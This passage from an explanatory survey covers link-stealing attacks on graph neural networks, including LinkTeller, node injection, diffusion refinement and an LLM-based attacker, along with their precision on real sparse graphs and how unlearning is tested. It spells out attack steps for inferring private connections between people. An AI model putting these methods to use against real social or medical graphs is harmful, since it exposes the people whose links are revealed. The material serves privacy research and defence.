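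They suggest that the GNN may have memorised these links during training. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the attack's queries included each node's other neighbours, while the predictor it was compared with used only features. Two very different papers can have neighbours on the same subject, and averaging over those neighbours would make the two papers' posteriors more similar even if the GNN's weights stored nothing about the link.

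A test of whether a model has memorised certain links must query it on a graph without them. *Lethe* (2026), a study of unlearning (trying to make a trained model forget particular data), runs all its queries on the graph without the deleted links. It measures the cosine distance between the posteriors of two nodes whose link the owner has deleted, and compares it with the distances for pairs that were never linked. Querying on the original graph would mix the two nodes' features again and inflate the score, regardless of what the weights had retained. An AUC of 0.5 means the posteriors no longer distinguish deleted links from pairs that never had one.

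### Language models and diffusion models as attackers

The attacks described so far reduce each node's features to distances or products of numbers. In citation graphs, the features come from text, which a language model can read directly. In *Large Language Models for Link Stealing Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the open language model Vicuna-7B to answer whether two papers were linked, given their titles, abstracts and posteriors.

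The table shows the percentage of node pairs that each of two attackers classified correctly. One attacker knew between 2,000 and 30,000 of the graph's links and trained the language model on them. (The paper calls this "white-box", although the attacker doesn't see the GNN's parameters.) The other knew no links and trained the model to predict whether two papers belonged to the same category, then used it to predict whether they were linked.

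| Graph | Some links known: best earlier method | Some links known: language model | No links known: best earlier method | No links known: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.8% | 90.3% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Citeseer | 90.9% | 93.3% | 88.4% | 90.5% |
| Pubmed | 86.7% | 94.1% | 84.9% | 79.4% |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 91.2% | 97.5% | 77.8% | 88.3% |

With some links known, the language model gained between 2 and 8 percentage points. With no known links, it scored more than 10 points above the earlier methods on Ogbn-arxiv, a graph of 169,343 papers, but more than 5 points below them on Pubmed. This second comparison somewhat favored the earlier methods, because Guan and colleagues reported the best of eight distance measures for each graph.

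One language model can attack several graphs because it accepts posteriors of any length. When it was trained on Ogbn-arxiv's links and tested on Cora, it was right 89.9% of the time, better than earlier attacks trained on Cora itself.

It is unclear how much of this success is link stealing. Without querying any GNN, a reader can often guess from two abstracts whether one paper cites the other. Guan and colleagues did not test the language model on the text alone, so their results don't show what the posteriors contributed. The unlinked pairs were also chosen at random, which helps the version trained on categories. On a graph with six classes, such as Citeseer, most of those pairs would belong to different classes and be easy to reject.

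Earlier attacks judge each pair of nodes separately, but real graphs have patterns that involve many pairs at once. Chen, Ma and Zheng's attack first uses an existing method to produce a rough version of the whole graph, then corrects it with a diffusion model, the kind of model that many image generators use to turn noise into pictures.

To train the diffusion model, the attacker adds random noise to the adjacency matrix of a graph they know, which may be part of the target's graph or a shadow dataset. The model learns the score, the direction in which to change a noisy matrix so that it looks more like a real one. The attacker then starts from the rough graph and repeats the update

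Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + (α/2) f(Aₜ₋₁, σ) + √α zₜ

where f is the learned score, σ is the noise level, α is the step size and zₜ is fresh random noise. As the steps go on, the noise level and the step size shrink. Ideally, the process removes false links that don't fit the usual pattern, including those between nodes that merely share a neighbour.

Chen, Ma and Zheng report an average AUC of 0.943, but the improvement over earlier attacks was uneven. When the attacker knew only part of the graph, the diffusion step raised the AUC of He and colleagues' attack on five of the eight graphs and lowered it on three, including Citeseer, where it fell from 0.973 to 0.905. When the attacker had only a shadow dataset, the AUC rose from 0.708 to 0.918 on ENZYMES and from 0.851 to 0.948 on Pubmed, but fell from 0.593 to 0.570 on AIDS.

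Some of the reported gains also depend on a weak baseline. Chen, Ma and Zheng attacked Citeseer with Cora as the shadow dataset and report that the diffusion step raised the AUC from 0.904 to 0.955. The original attack by He and colleagues had already reached 0.965 on the same pair of datasets without diffusion. When the target was Cora and the shadow dataset was Pubmed, the diffusion attack reached 0.896 and the original attack 0.917.

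### Graph neural networks that use language-model features

Many GNNs for documents or user profiles now use features from a language model instead of word counts. In *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined whether these richer features make links easier to steal. They combined six ways of producing the features with seven GNN designs, giving 42 target models, and ran their main tests on six graphs of papers, products and social-media users.

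Their link attacks were the simplest kind, using the distance between two posteriors with no training and no known links. One attack used Euclidean distance and the other used Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences. The two are equivalent on the social graphs, Instagram and Reddit, because each graph has only two classes. For posteriors (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q), the Manhattan distance is 2|p − q| and the Euclidean distance is √2·|p − q|, so both rank the node pairs in the same order.

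The attacks generally had a higher AUC against GNNs that used language-model features than against those that used older text features. The audit shows the main comparison in a chart and doesn't give an average increase. The six kinds of language-model features gave similar results, so the effect does not seem to depend on one particular language model. The same features also made the GNNs more accurate. On a graph of Amazon products, they raised the accuracy of a graph convolutional network from 65.6% to as much as 83.1%, though on Reddit the gain was less than 3 points.

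He, Wen and colleagues compared distances on a graph of recent research papers to find out why the attacks improved. With features from the language model Linq-Embed-Mistral, linked papers moved closer together and unlinked papers further apart. This could happen without the GNN revealing any more about its private links, because a language model produces similar features for two papers on the same subject even when they use different words. An attacker who has the papers' text could run the same language model and compare the features directly. The added risk is clearest for an attacker who sees the posteriors but not the text, such as a company that receives a social network's predictions without its users' profiles.

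## How does changing one node's input reveal its neighbours?

The attacks in the previous section compare a GNN's posteriors without changing its input. An attacker who can also change the input can alter one node's features and see which other nodes' predictions change. In a graph convolutional network, features travel only along links, so a changed prediction is better evidence of a connection than similar posteriors are. Papers R and S, which seemed to be linked only because they had the same features, would no longer cause a false alarm, because altering R's features leaves S's output unchanged.

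### The LinkTeller attack

Wu, Long and colleagues designed an attack called LinkTeller. The attacker, Bob, holds the features and queries a GNN that Alice trained with her private links. He chooses n users and looks for the links among them.

1. He sends the features of all the users and records their posteriors, P.
2. He multiplies the features of one user, v, by 1 + Δ, where Δ is a small number, leaves everyone else's features alone and queries again. This gives him new posteriors, P′.
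3. For every other user u, he computes the influence of v on u, which is ‖P′ᵤ − Pᵤ‖ / Δ. This is the size of the change in u's posterior relative to the size of the change he made.
4. He repeats steps 2 and 3 for each of the n users.
5. He ranks all the pairs by influence and marks the top m = k·n(n − 1)/2 as linked, where k is his guess at the graph's density, the share of pairs that are linked.

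Among 500 users there are 124,750 pairs, so a guess of 0.4% leads Bob to mark 499 of them.

Bob doesn't need a shadow dataset, known links or knowledge of the GNN's design, but he does need numerical outputs. Wu, Long and colleagues leave an attack that uses only labels as an open problem. The GNN also has to return the same output for the same query, which GraphSAGE may not do because it uses random sampling. Alice's system must also process the queried users together, because otherwise changing one user's features could not affect anyone else's output.

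### A path of three nodes

Suppose node a is linked to b, and b is linked to c. Each node has a single feature equal to 1. The GNN consists of two graph convolutions with no weights and no nonlinear function, so its outputs are Â²X. If each node counts as its own neighbour, d is 2 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c. The relevant entries of Â are 1/2 for a with itself, 1/3 for b with itself, and 1/√6, or 0.408, for each of the two links.

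A change at a can reach b in two ways. It can stay at a during the first convolution and cross to b in the second, or cross first and then stay at b. The influence of a on b is the sum of the two:

½ · 0.408 + 0.408 · ⅓ = 0.340

It can reach c only by crossing a link in both convolutions, so the influence of a on c is

0.408 · 0.408 = 0.167

If Bob raises a's feature from 1 to 1.01, b's output goes from 1.1249 to 1.1283, and c's goes from 0.9235 to 0.9252. The two real links, a–b and b–c, each have an influence of 0.340 and rank above the pair a–c. Bob classifies all three pairs correctly if he guesses that two-thirds of them are linked, but he wrongly marks a–c as linked if he guesses that all of them are.

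With a single convolution, c would not have responded at all, because a change spreads only one link per layer. Against one layer, as Wu, Long and colleagues point out, Bob can simply mark every pair with a nonzero influence. Further layers shrink the gap between b and c:

| Layers | Influence of a on b | Influence of a on c | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.167 | 2.0 |
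| 3 | 0.352 | 0.222 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.350 | 0.255 | 1.4 |
| Very many | 0.350 | 0.286 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the influence between two nodes u and v has settled at √(dᵤdᵥ) divided by the sum of d over all nodes, which depends only on how many links each node has. Any two well-connected nodes therefore have a high influence on each other, whether or not they are linked.

Two-step neighbours can cause errors even with two layers, because Bob ranks all the pairs together. If two popular users are linked, have nine neighbours each and share none, d is 10 for both, and the influence of one on the other is (1/10) · (1/10 + 1/10) = 0.02. The unlinked pair a–c, at 0.167, ranks far above them.

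In a trained network, the influence also depends on the weights and features. Wu, Long and colleagues acknowledge that neighbours are not guaranteed to have the highest influence values, but argue that training generally favours weights that pass information between linked nodes because this helps the network predict labels.

### What LinkTeller recovered

For the inductive setting, Wu, Long and colleagues used eight datasets: six friendship graphs from the streaming site Twitch (one per country), a graph of protein interactions called PPI, and a graph of Flickr images. They trained one GNN on the Spanish Twitch graph and attacked its predictions on the other five Twitch graphs, so they attacked seven graphs in total. In each run they drew 500 nodes at random and looked for the links among them. The two baselines, both from He and colleagues, ranked pairs of nodes by the correlation distance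 between their posteriors or between their features.

The table gives precision and recall, in percent, for an attacker who knows the density to one significant digit. The GNNs had two layers, except in the last column.

| Graph | Pairs that are linked | LinkTeller | Posterior distance | Feature distance | LinkTeller, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch-RU | 0.43% | 71.8 / 78.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.1 / 1.2 | 45.7 / 50.0 |
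| Twitch-DE | 0.32% | 81.2 / 77.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 32.7 / 31.3 |
| Twitch-FR | 0.53% | 84.1 / 78.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 50.1 / 46.6 |
| Twitch-ENGB | 0.15% | 67.9 / 72.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 48.7 / 51.7 |
| Twitch-PTBR | 1.6% | 78.7 / 80.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.3 / 4.7 | 46.3 / 46.0 |
| PPI | 0.20% | 89.5 / 91.9 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.1 | not tested |
| Flickr | 0.01% | 33.8 / 32.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | not tested |

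These results are strong for such sparse graphs. On Twitch-RU, LinkTeller was right about seven times in ten, while random guessing would be right about once in 230 tries. On PPI, the GNN was less accurate than an ordinary network trained on the features alone, so an owner who used the GNN would expose most of the links and get worse predictions.

The zeros for posterior distance are partly an artefact. The Twitch task, detecting whether a streamer uses explicit language, has only two classes, so correlation distance is as poor a choice here as it was against the fake-account detector. The baseline also failed on PPI and Flickr, which have more classes. But the posterior-only attacks of Wu, He and colleagues did work on inductive GNNs, so the failure comes from this simple distance rather than from posteriors in general.

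LinkTeller performed worst on Flickr. Wu, Long and colleagues suggest that the GNN had not learned the structure of such a sparse graph very well. The result is also noisy. At a density of 0.01%, a sample of 500 nodes contains only about a dozen links, and precision varied by 13 points between runs.

Wu, Long and colleagues write that adding a third layer to the network lowered LinkTeller's performance only a little. This fits their AUC figures, which stayed between 0.91 and 0.97 on the Twitch graphs. But precision on Twitch-DE fell from 81.2% to 32.7%, so about two thirds of the links LinkTeller inferred there were wrong. They did not test deeper networks because, they say, these classify poorly anyway.

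LinkTeller also did much worse against graph attention networks, with a precision of 12.7% on PPI and 5.9% on Flickr. Those networks had three layers, which may explain some of the drop.

The transductive test followed He and colleagues in using equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. LinkTeller's precision and recall were both 99.5% on Cora and 99.7% on Citeseer and Pubmed. Posterior distance reached 86.7%, 90.1% and 78.8% on the same three datasets. This test is much easier, because random guessing has a precision of 50%. Most random unlinked pairs in a large sparse graph are also more than two links apart, so their influence on each other in a two-layer network is exactly zero.

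### The cost of a wrong density guess

Bob's guess at the density affects only where he cuts the ranking. On Twitch-RU, Wu, Long and colleagues varied it from a quarter of the true value to four times that value:

| Guess | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the true density | 95.1% | 26.0% |
| Half | 87.9% | 48.1% |
| Correct | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Double | 43.5% | 95.0% |
| Four times | 22.5% | 98.1% |

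Most of the loss from misjudging the number of links follows directly from how many pairs Bob marks. He can find at most about a quarter of the links if he marks a quarter as many pairs as there are links, and at most about a quarter of his marks can be right if he marks four times as many. The attack comes close to both limits, so a bad guess worsens the list of pairs he marks but not the ranking he draws it from. A low guess is better for an attacker who wants a few near-certain links.

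Wu, Long and colleagues suggest two ways for Bob to improve his guess of the graph's density. He can use the density of a similar public graph, or start with a low guess and raise it until the attack marks a link he already knows about. If he knows several linked and unlinked pairs, he can compute their influences and set the cut-off directly.

### Adding a node to the graph

Bob has to alter the features of the people he is investigating. Zari and colleagues instead assume a service that lets users add a node and link it to an existing one, much as a new account sends a friend request. Their attacker records the class probabilities for a set of candidates, attaches a new node to the target, and records the probabilities again. For each candidate, the attacker adds up the absolute changes. Candidates whose total exceeds a threshold count as the target's neighbours.

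The path a–b–c shows why this can separate neighbours more cleanly than LinkTeller does. In the same two-layer network, attaching a new node with the feature 10 to a raises b's output by 1.19 and lowers c's by 0.03. Each convolution carries features across one link, so the new node's features reach a and then b, but not c. The output for c changes only because a's extra link lowers a's weight in the sum at b.

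This works only if the new node's features stand out. If its feature is 1, the same as a's, its contribution at b almost cancels the effect of a's extra link. Then b moves by 0.037 and c by 0.031, and the attacker can hardly tell them apart.

Zari and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the features, using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Features of the new node | Twitch-FR | Twitch-RU | Flickr |
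|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value of each feature among candidates of other classes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| All ones | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Copy of a typical node from another class | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Copy of the target | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Copy of the target, slightly shifted | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| All zeros | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| LinkTeller, no new node | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

On the Twitch graphs, adding a node beat LinkTeller only when the node had conspicuous features, not when it resembled the target. On Flickr, even a near-copy of the target raised the score from 0.32 to 0.89. This is some evidence against the suggestion that the Flickr GNN had barely learned to use the links, since a change at one node clearly affected the predictions for nodes linked to it.

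These scores are close to the best case because Zari and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which requires knowing the true links. They suggest that a real attacker could estimate the density and pick the candidates with the largest changes, as Bob does. LinkTeller had a similar advantage in the comparison because it used the correct density.

Adding a third layer also weakened this attack. With all-ones features, its precision on Twitch-FR fell from 99.1% to 85.1% and its recall from 99.6% to 81.6%. Zari and colleagues attribute the drop to dilution, since a deeper network mixes the new node's features with those of many more nodes. Another reason may be that two-step neighbours also respond, because the new node's features can travel as far beyond the target in a three-layer network as LinkTeller's change does in a two-layer one. Consistent with this, LinkTeller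 had similar precision and recall against two layers, at 84.1% and 78.2%.

### Infiltration with two new nodes

An attacker who attaches one node still has to read other people's predictions. Infiltration attacks, such as Infiltrator (Meng et al., 2023), also add nodes to the graph. In the version that *GRID* describes, the attacker attaches a new node to one end of a suspected link and reads that node's prediction, then attaches a second new node to the other end and reads the first node's prediction again. A large change suggests that the link exists.

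On the path, the first new node is attached to a. If the second is attached to b, which is linked to a, the first node's output in the two-layer network changes by 0.018. If the second is attached to c instead, the output does not change. The test is exact here, but the signal is small. The change comes from b's extra link, which lowers b's weight in the sum at a. The second node's features cannot reach the first, because the two new nodes are three links apart and two layers carry features only two links.

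A two-layer network that weights all of a node's neighbours equally would show no change in either case, because b's weight at a would not depend on how many links b has. With three layers, the second node's features affect the output if a and b are linked, and the attacker can amplify the signal by making those features large. Greater depth can therefore help this attack at first, although it weakens the other two.

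Song, Kabir and Mehnaz also read the effect from a node that the attacker controls. In a fixed graph, their attacker reweights features between the two readings instead of adding links. Unlike Zari and colleagues, they found that the choice of starting features made little difference in this setting. They note that the strength of the change doesn't affect the ranking, because it is the same for all candidates.

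Extra nodes can also solve the density problem. In *CGP* (Tian, Hu and Ye, 2024), the attacker sets up a group of malicious nodes, which lets them infer links without estimating how many the graph has. The attacker also rearranges the links among these nodes to make the GNN leak more. This raised the F1 score by up to 4% with the attacker controlling fewer than 5% of the nodes. The gain is modest, given that 5% of the Twitch-FR graph would be about 330 fake accounts.

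### Queries, traces and access

LinkTeller makes 2n queries to find the links among n nodes, because the published algorithm repeats the unaltered query for each node. Bob could reuse the first answer and make only n + 1 queries. Either way, each query contains all the nodes. The other two attacks make smaller queries but have to change the graph. The table compares the attacks for the 500-node samples in the experiments.

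| | LinkTeller | One new node | Two new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's neighbours among 499 candidates | 2 queries, each with all 500 nodes | 1 new node, 2 predictions per candidate | 1 new node for the target and 1 per candidate, about 500 predictions |
| All links among the 500 | 1,000 queries, or 501 with the first answer saved | Up to 500 new nodes | Up to 500 new nodes, added in pairs as the tests require |
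| Access it needs | Everyone's features, and permission to submit altered ones | Permission to add a node and a link, and other people's predictions | Permission to add nodes and links, and predictions for the attacker's own node |
| What it can do without | Any change to the graph | Other people's features, if the new node's are all ones | Other people's features and predictions |
| What the owner could notice | The same nodes again and again, with one altered each time | A new node with odd features, and repeated queries about the same people | Many new nodes with one link each |

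LinkTeller takes the least effort to map a whole group, at between 11 and 31 seconds per sample in the experiments. It is also the easiest method to detect. Wu, Long and colleagues write that its query pattern clearly distinguishes it from ordinary use, and they suggest limiting how often anyone can query the same nodes. The limit would have to apply to each node, since several honest users may ask about the same people. The researchers offer no guarantee that such detection works.

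An even simpler check could stop the attack on some data. If each feature records a yes or no as 1 or 0, multiplying it by 1 + Δ produces values that no honest user would send. Zari and colleagues make this criticism of LinkTeller, but their own best results have a similar weakness. An all-ones node on Twitch would be a user with all 3,170 features, including every game and every location. Copying a typical node from another class is less conspicuous and still reached F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.96, but the attacker needs to know that node's features.

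On a social network, someone also has to accept the new node's friend request. If the attacker adds one node, only the target has to accept, and the target's friends never hear from the attacker. Adding two nodes requires both people in the suspected link to accept a request from a stranger. Zari and colleagues say it is debatable whether this is a practical way to map an entire graph. It suits an attacker who wants to know about one person. LinkTeller is a better fit for a partner like Bob, who already has everyone's features and a reason to send them in bulk.

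## How often would a link-stealing attack be right on a real graph?

Researchers usually test posterior-based attacks on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. Real graphs have far more unlinked pairs than linked ones, so an attacker who checked every pair would get much lower precision than the published figures.

### From a balanced sample to the whole graph

The simplest attack by He and colleagues, which clusters pairs by the distance between their posteriors, had a precision of 78.8% and a recall of 99.1% on Citeseer. These two figures give the false-alarm rate, the share of unlinked pairs that the attack flags as linked. In a sample of 1,000 linked and 1,000 unlinked pairs, the attack would flag 991 of the linked pairs. Since those are 78.8% of all the pairs it flags, it would also flag 267 unlinked pairs, a false-alarm rate of 26.7%.

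Citeseer has 3,327 nodes and therefore 5,532,801 pairs, of which 4,732 are linked. The table applies the same two rates to all of them.

| | Balanced sample | All pairs in Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Linked pairs flagged | 991 of 1,000 | 4,689 of 4,732 |
| Unlinked pairs flagged | 267 of 1,000 | about 1,474,000 of 5,528,069 |
| Precision | 78.8% | 0.32% |

Only one flagged pair in 315 is a real link. Random guessing would be right once in 1,169 tries, so the attack improves the odds less than fourfold. (*Lethe* lists about 9,200 links for Citeseer, probably because it counts each one in both directions. Even that count would only raise the precision to 0.6%.)

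The general rule is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of pairs that are linked, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate. For half the flagged pairs to be real at the same recall, F would have to fall from 26.7% to 0.085%.

Precision would still fall sharply over the whole graph if the attacker had more background knowledge. An attacker with node features and half of Citeseer's links had a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3% in the balanced test. Over the whole graph, the precision would be 0.76%, and the attacker would already know about half the links found. On Pubmed, which has about 19,700 nodes and 44,300 links, the simplest attack's precision would fall from 69.1% to about 0.05%.

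The AUC is the same in both columns of the table because it compares one linked pair with one unlinked pair. Citeseer's AUC of 0.959 means a random unlinked pair outranks a random linked pair 4.1% of the time. Among 1,000 unlinked pairs, about 41 outrank the average link, and in the whole graph about 227,000 do. The AUC is therefore useful for comparing attacks across graphs, but it doesn't show how many false alarms an attacker would have to sort through. Accuracy is even less informative, because a program that marked every pair in Citeseer as unlinked would be 99.9% accurate and find no links.

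### Flagging only the closest pairs

An attacker can accept lower recall and flag only the pairs with the closest posteriors. In *Revisiting Asymmetries in Black-box Link Stealing against Graph Neural Networks*, Agbaje and Olufowobi (2026) measured the share of links such an attack finds at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With correlation distance, it found 20.3% of the links on Cora, 20.7% on Citeseer and practically none on Pubmed, even though its AUC on Pubmed was 0.873, compared with 0.926 on Cora and 0.959 on Citeseer.

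Over all of Citeseer's pairs, an attack with these rates would find about 980 real links and raise about 5,500 false alarms, a precision of 15%. That is almost 50 times the clustering attack's precision, though this attack would miss four-fifths of the links.

The 15% is uncertain because the test was small. Agbaje and Olufowobi list only 912 pairs for Citeseer. If half of them were unlinked, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would amount to less than one pair, so the test measured how many links outranked all of the roughly 456 unlinked pairs. Seeing no false alarms among 456 pairs is statistically compatible with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 0.66%. At that rate, the precision over the whole graph would be under 3%.

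### Reconstructing the whole graph

*Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* directly measured how well an attacker can reconstruct all of a graph's links at once, which is called topology inference. The attacker knows how many links the graph has, ranks every pair of nodes, and predicts links for that many of the top-ranked pairs. One version ranks pairs by the distance between their posteriors, another by the confidence of a trained link-stealing classifier, and a third by influence, using the infiltration method from the previous section.

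The paper scores each reconstruction by its Jaccard similarity, J, which is the number of correctly inferred links divided by the number of links that appear in either the real or the inferred graph. Both graphs have the same number of links, so the share of inferred links that are correct is 2J / (1 + J). The table gives this share for attacks on a graph convolutional network.

| Graph | Pairs that are linked | Posterior distance | Trained classifier | Influence |
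|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.15% | 19% | 16% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 0.09% | 20% | 18% | 100% |
| Emory (social network) | 3.2% | 13% | 12% | 100% |

On Citeseer, one guess in five was right when the attacker could only compare posteriors. This figure is better evidence than the 15% calculated above because it comes from the whole graph. The same family of attack was 88% accurate on a balanced sample of 1,000 Citeseer pairs.

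The attacks look stronger in the paper's main experiments, which used groups of 100 nodes. On Citeseer, about 30% of the guesses based on posterior distance were right. The researchers built each group by starting at one node and following links outwards. A connected group of 100 nodes has at least 99 links among its 4,950 pairs, so at least 2% of the pairs are linked, more than 20 times the share in the full graph.

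The influence attack found every link in all three graphs with no false alarms. A sparse graph therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can alter the input and see how the predictions change. LinkTeller's precision on sparse graphs also suggests this.

But the perfect score also depends on unlimited queries and on knowing the exact number of links. The paper says that statistics agencies publish these counts for large social networks. Such counts are less likely to exist for a hospital's patient records.

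The paper also measured how well the inferred graphs revealed Cora's communities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The two posterior-based attacks scored 0.15 and 0.13, and the influence attack scored 1. The paper counts all three as successes, but a score of 0.15 means the inferred communities barely resemble the real ones.

### When a shortlist is still harmful

A typical paper in Citeseer has about three links among 3,326 possible partners. The clustering attack would flag almost 900 partners for each paper, too many to be very useful. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the list shrinks to about four, of which 0.6 on average are real. If the nodes were people, an investigator could check four names by hand, but the people wrongly named would also come under suspicion.

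Precision also rises when the attacker starts with a few suspects instead of the whole graph. Suppose an employer believes that an employee is in contact with one of ten journalists who cover the company's industry, so each has a 10% chance of being the contact. If the clustering attack flags one of them, that journalist's chance rises to 29%. If the stricter attack flags one, the chance rises to 96%, assuming a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That rate is optimistic here, because these journalists would resemble the employee more than random people would.

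An attacker may also want to rule out a link. The clustering attack misses about 43 of Citeseer's links, so a pair of nodes it doesn't flag has about a one in 95,000 chance of being linked.

### How much comes from the model?

An attacker can often guess links without querying the target model. On Citeseer, He and colleagues report an AUC of 0.878 for an attacker who has only the node features. At that AUC, the average link would rank below about 674,000 unlinked pairs, compared with 227,000 for posteriors and 2.8 million for random guessing. Features alone therefore remove about three-quarters of the unlinked pairs that random guessing would rank above the average link, and posteriors remove more.

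On most of the other graphs that Wu and colleagues tested, the features alone did better than the posteriors. On one of the Amazon graphs, facts about shared neighbours did better than the posteriors. For an attacker who already had the features, the target model's outputs raised the AUC in those tests by only about 0.08 on average.

The predicted classes alone explain much of the success on balanced samples. Judging by Agbaje and Olufowobi's figures, only 34 of about 456 Citeseer links joined papers with different predicted classes. A rule that marked every same-class pair as linked would therefore find about 93% of the links. If the six classes were equal in size, it would wrongly flag 17% of the unlinked pairs. Its precision on a balanced sample would then be about 85%, higher than the clustering attack's 78.8%, although the rule only sorts papers by subject. Over the whole graph, its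 precision would be about 0.5%.

Most linked pairs share a class and most random unlinked pairs do not, so the usual AUC partly measures how well an attack separates classes. *VertexSerum* (2023) identifies this problem in earlier evaluations and proposes calculating the AUC only among pairs from the same class, where attacks do much worse.

### Which links are most exposed

In *Demystifying Uneven Vulnerability of Link Stealing Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) scored pairs with the same predicted class separately from pairs with different predicted classes. The table shows the AUC for cosine distance against graph convolutional networks.

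| Graph | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.697 | 0.926 |
| Citeseer | 0.738 | 0.934 |
| Pubmed | 0.777 | 0.932 |
| PROTEINS (chemical graph) | 0.501 | 0.965 |
| Credit (bank customers) | 0.776 | 0.532 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 0.905 | 0.821 |

On the first four graphs, links between classes were much easier to detect than links within a class. An example with simple averaging shows why. Suppose papers in class A have the value 0 and papers in class B have the value 1. Paper P is in class A and paper Q is in class B, and each has three neighbours in its own class and one in the other. Averaging each paper with its neighbours gives P the value 0.2 and Q the value 0.8, a distance of 0.6. If P and Q are also linked to each other, the values become 0.33 and 0.67, and the distance shrinks to 0.33. If P and Q are instead both in class A, each with three neighbours in class A and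 one in class B, both have the value 0.2 without a link between them and 0.17 with one. The distance is 0 either way, so it can't be used to detect the link.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for two classes, assuming that the values are normally distributed and that most links are within a class. In their formula, the effect of a link grows with the distance between the class averages. They conclude that a GNN may expose more links if it separates the classes better. The proof does not explain the results on Credit and Ogbn-arxiv, where links within a class were easier to detect.

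An attacker who knows that the risk differs between groups can use a separate threshold for each. On PROTEINS, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of different-class pairs classified correctly this way from 63.4% to 98.2%, but the share for all pairs rose only from 51.1% to 51.4%. The new threshold marks fewer different-class pairs as linked, so the gain comes from rejecting unlinked pairs rather than from finding links.

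Agbaje and Olufowobi attribute the difficulty within classes to the posteriors. If two nodes have the same predicted class, both posteriors peak at the same entry, so the distance between them can be close to 0 whether or not the nodes are linked. The useful differences are in the smaller probabilities, and they barely affect ordinary distances. Their attack, which needs no known links, rescales the posteriors within each predicted class so that these small differences count for more.

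The rescaling usually raised the AUC, but it did not always help an attacker who needs few false alarms. For same-class pairs on Citeseer, it raised the AUC for correlation distance from 0.835 to 0.895 but lowered the share of links found at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from 22.1% to 16.9%. With Manhattan distance, that share rose from 20.0% to 36.6%. These percentages are based on even fewer unlinked pairs than before, perhaps 80.

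A test on Ogbn-products, a very large product graph, is more reliable because it used over 12 million pairs. Against a graph convolutional network, the rescaling raised the share of same-class links found with cosine distance from 2.7% to 16.1%. Against a graph attention network, the share rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Even the stronger attack would not be precise on a graph of this size, because with two million nodes, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about two billion pairs as linked.

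The AUC can also be misleading about which links are more exposed. On Cora, an attack using correlation distance had an AUC of 0.923 for different-class pairs and 0.746 for same-class pairs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it found 16.4% of the different-class links and 22.9% of the same-class links. An owner who relied on the AUC would protect the different-class links first, although an attacker who accepted few false alarms would find a larger share of the same-class links.

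### Testing whether a model has forgotten a link

Owners can also use link stealing as a test. European data-protection law lets people ask for their data to be deleted, and a user might ask a social network to remove a past connection from a trained model. Retraining a large model for every request takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for unlearning methods that need less.

*Lethe*, a benchmark for such methods, shows why the model's accuracy cannot be used to test whether they work. On the citation graph DBLP, a graph convolutional network classified 82.5% of the test nodes correctly when trained on the full graph, and 82.3% when retrained with half the links removed. An owner who ignored a deletion request would therefore see almost the same accuracy as one who retrained the model.

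The *Lethe* benchmark uses three attacks to tell deleted links from pairs of nodes that were never linked: posterior comparison, LinkTeller and a general test for whether data was used in training. It covers 15 unlearning methods and eight graphs, but leaves Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed out of its main results. Retraining on these small graphs takes only seconds, which is faster than some unlearning methods.

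The AUC suits this test better than a search for unknown links, because the owner already knows which links to check. But a score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the model retains information about the deleted links. Deleted links usually join similar nodes, so even a model trained without them would give similar posteriors to the two nodes in many of those links. A fairer test compares the score with the AUC for a model retrained without the links. Because the AUC is an average, a low score can also hide a few links that the model still reveals, a weakness that Agbaje and Olufowobi also found in ordinary attack scores.

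*Lethe* therefore also varies which links the owner deletes. It scores each link by how many paths through the network's layers pass along it, giving more weight to paths that carry more of a node's features. For a two-layer graph convolutional network, the score is the sum of the two nodes' row totals in Â. A link with a high score has many alternative routes around it, so it should leave a weaker trace and be easier to unlearn than a link in a sparse part of the graph. Earlier evaluations deleted links at random, and *Lethe* found that choosing them by this score could make unlearning methods fail systematically against the attacks.

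## How can a graph neural network itself be copied?

To copy a GNN itself, rather than steal links, an attacker must collect enough of its answers to train a surrogate. Unlike an image classifier's answer, each GNN answer also depends on neighbouring inputs. If every node has four neighbours and the neighbourhoods don't overlap, an answer about one node depends on 17 nodes in a two-layer network and 485 in a five-layer network. The attacker has to supply the features and links of all these nodes or do without some of them.

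A transductive GNN gives the same answer each time it is queried about the same node. *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks*, an early study from 2019, points out that the attacker must therefore change the graph to get new labels, by adding or deleting nodes or by altering features. Its attack repeatedly altered part of the target's graph and trained a surrogate on the labels for all the altered versions. The surrogate's fidelity was about 80%.

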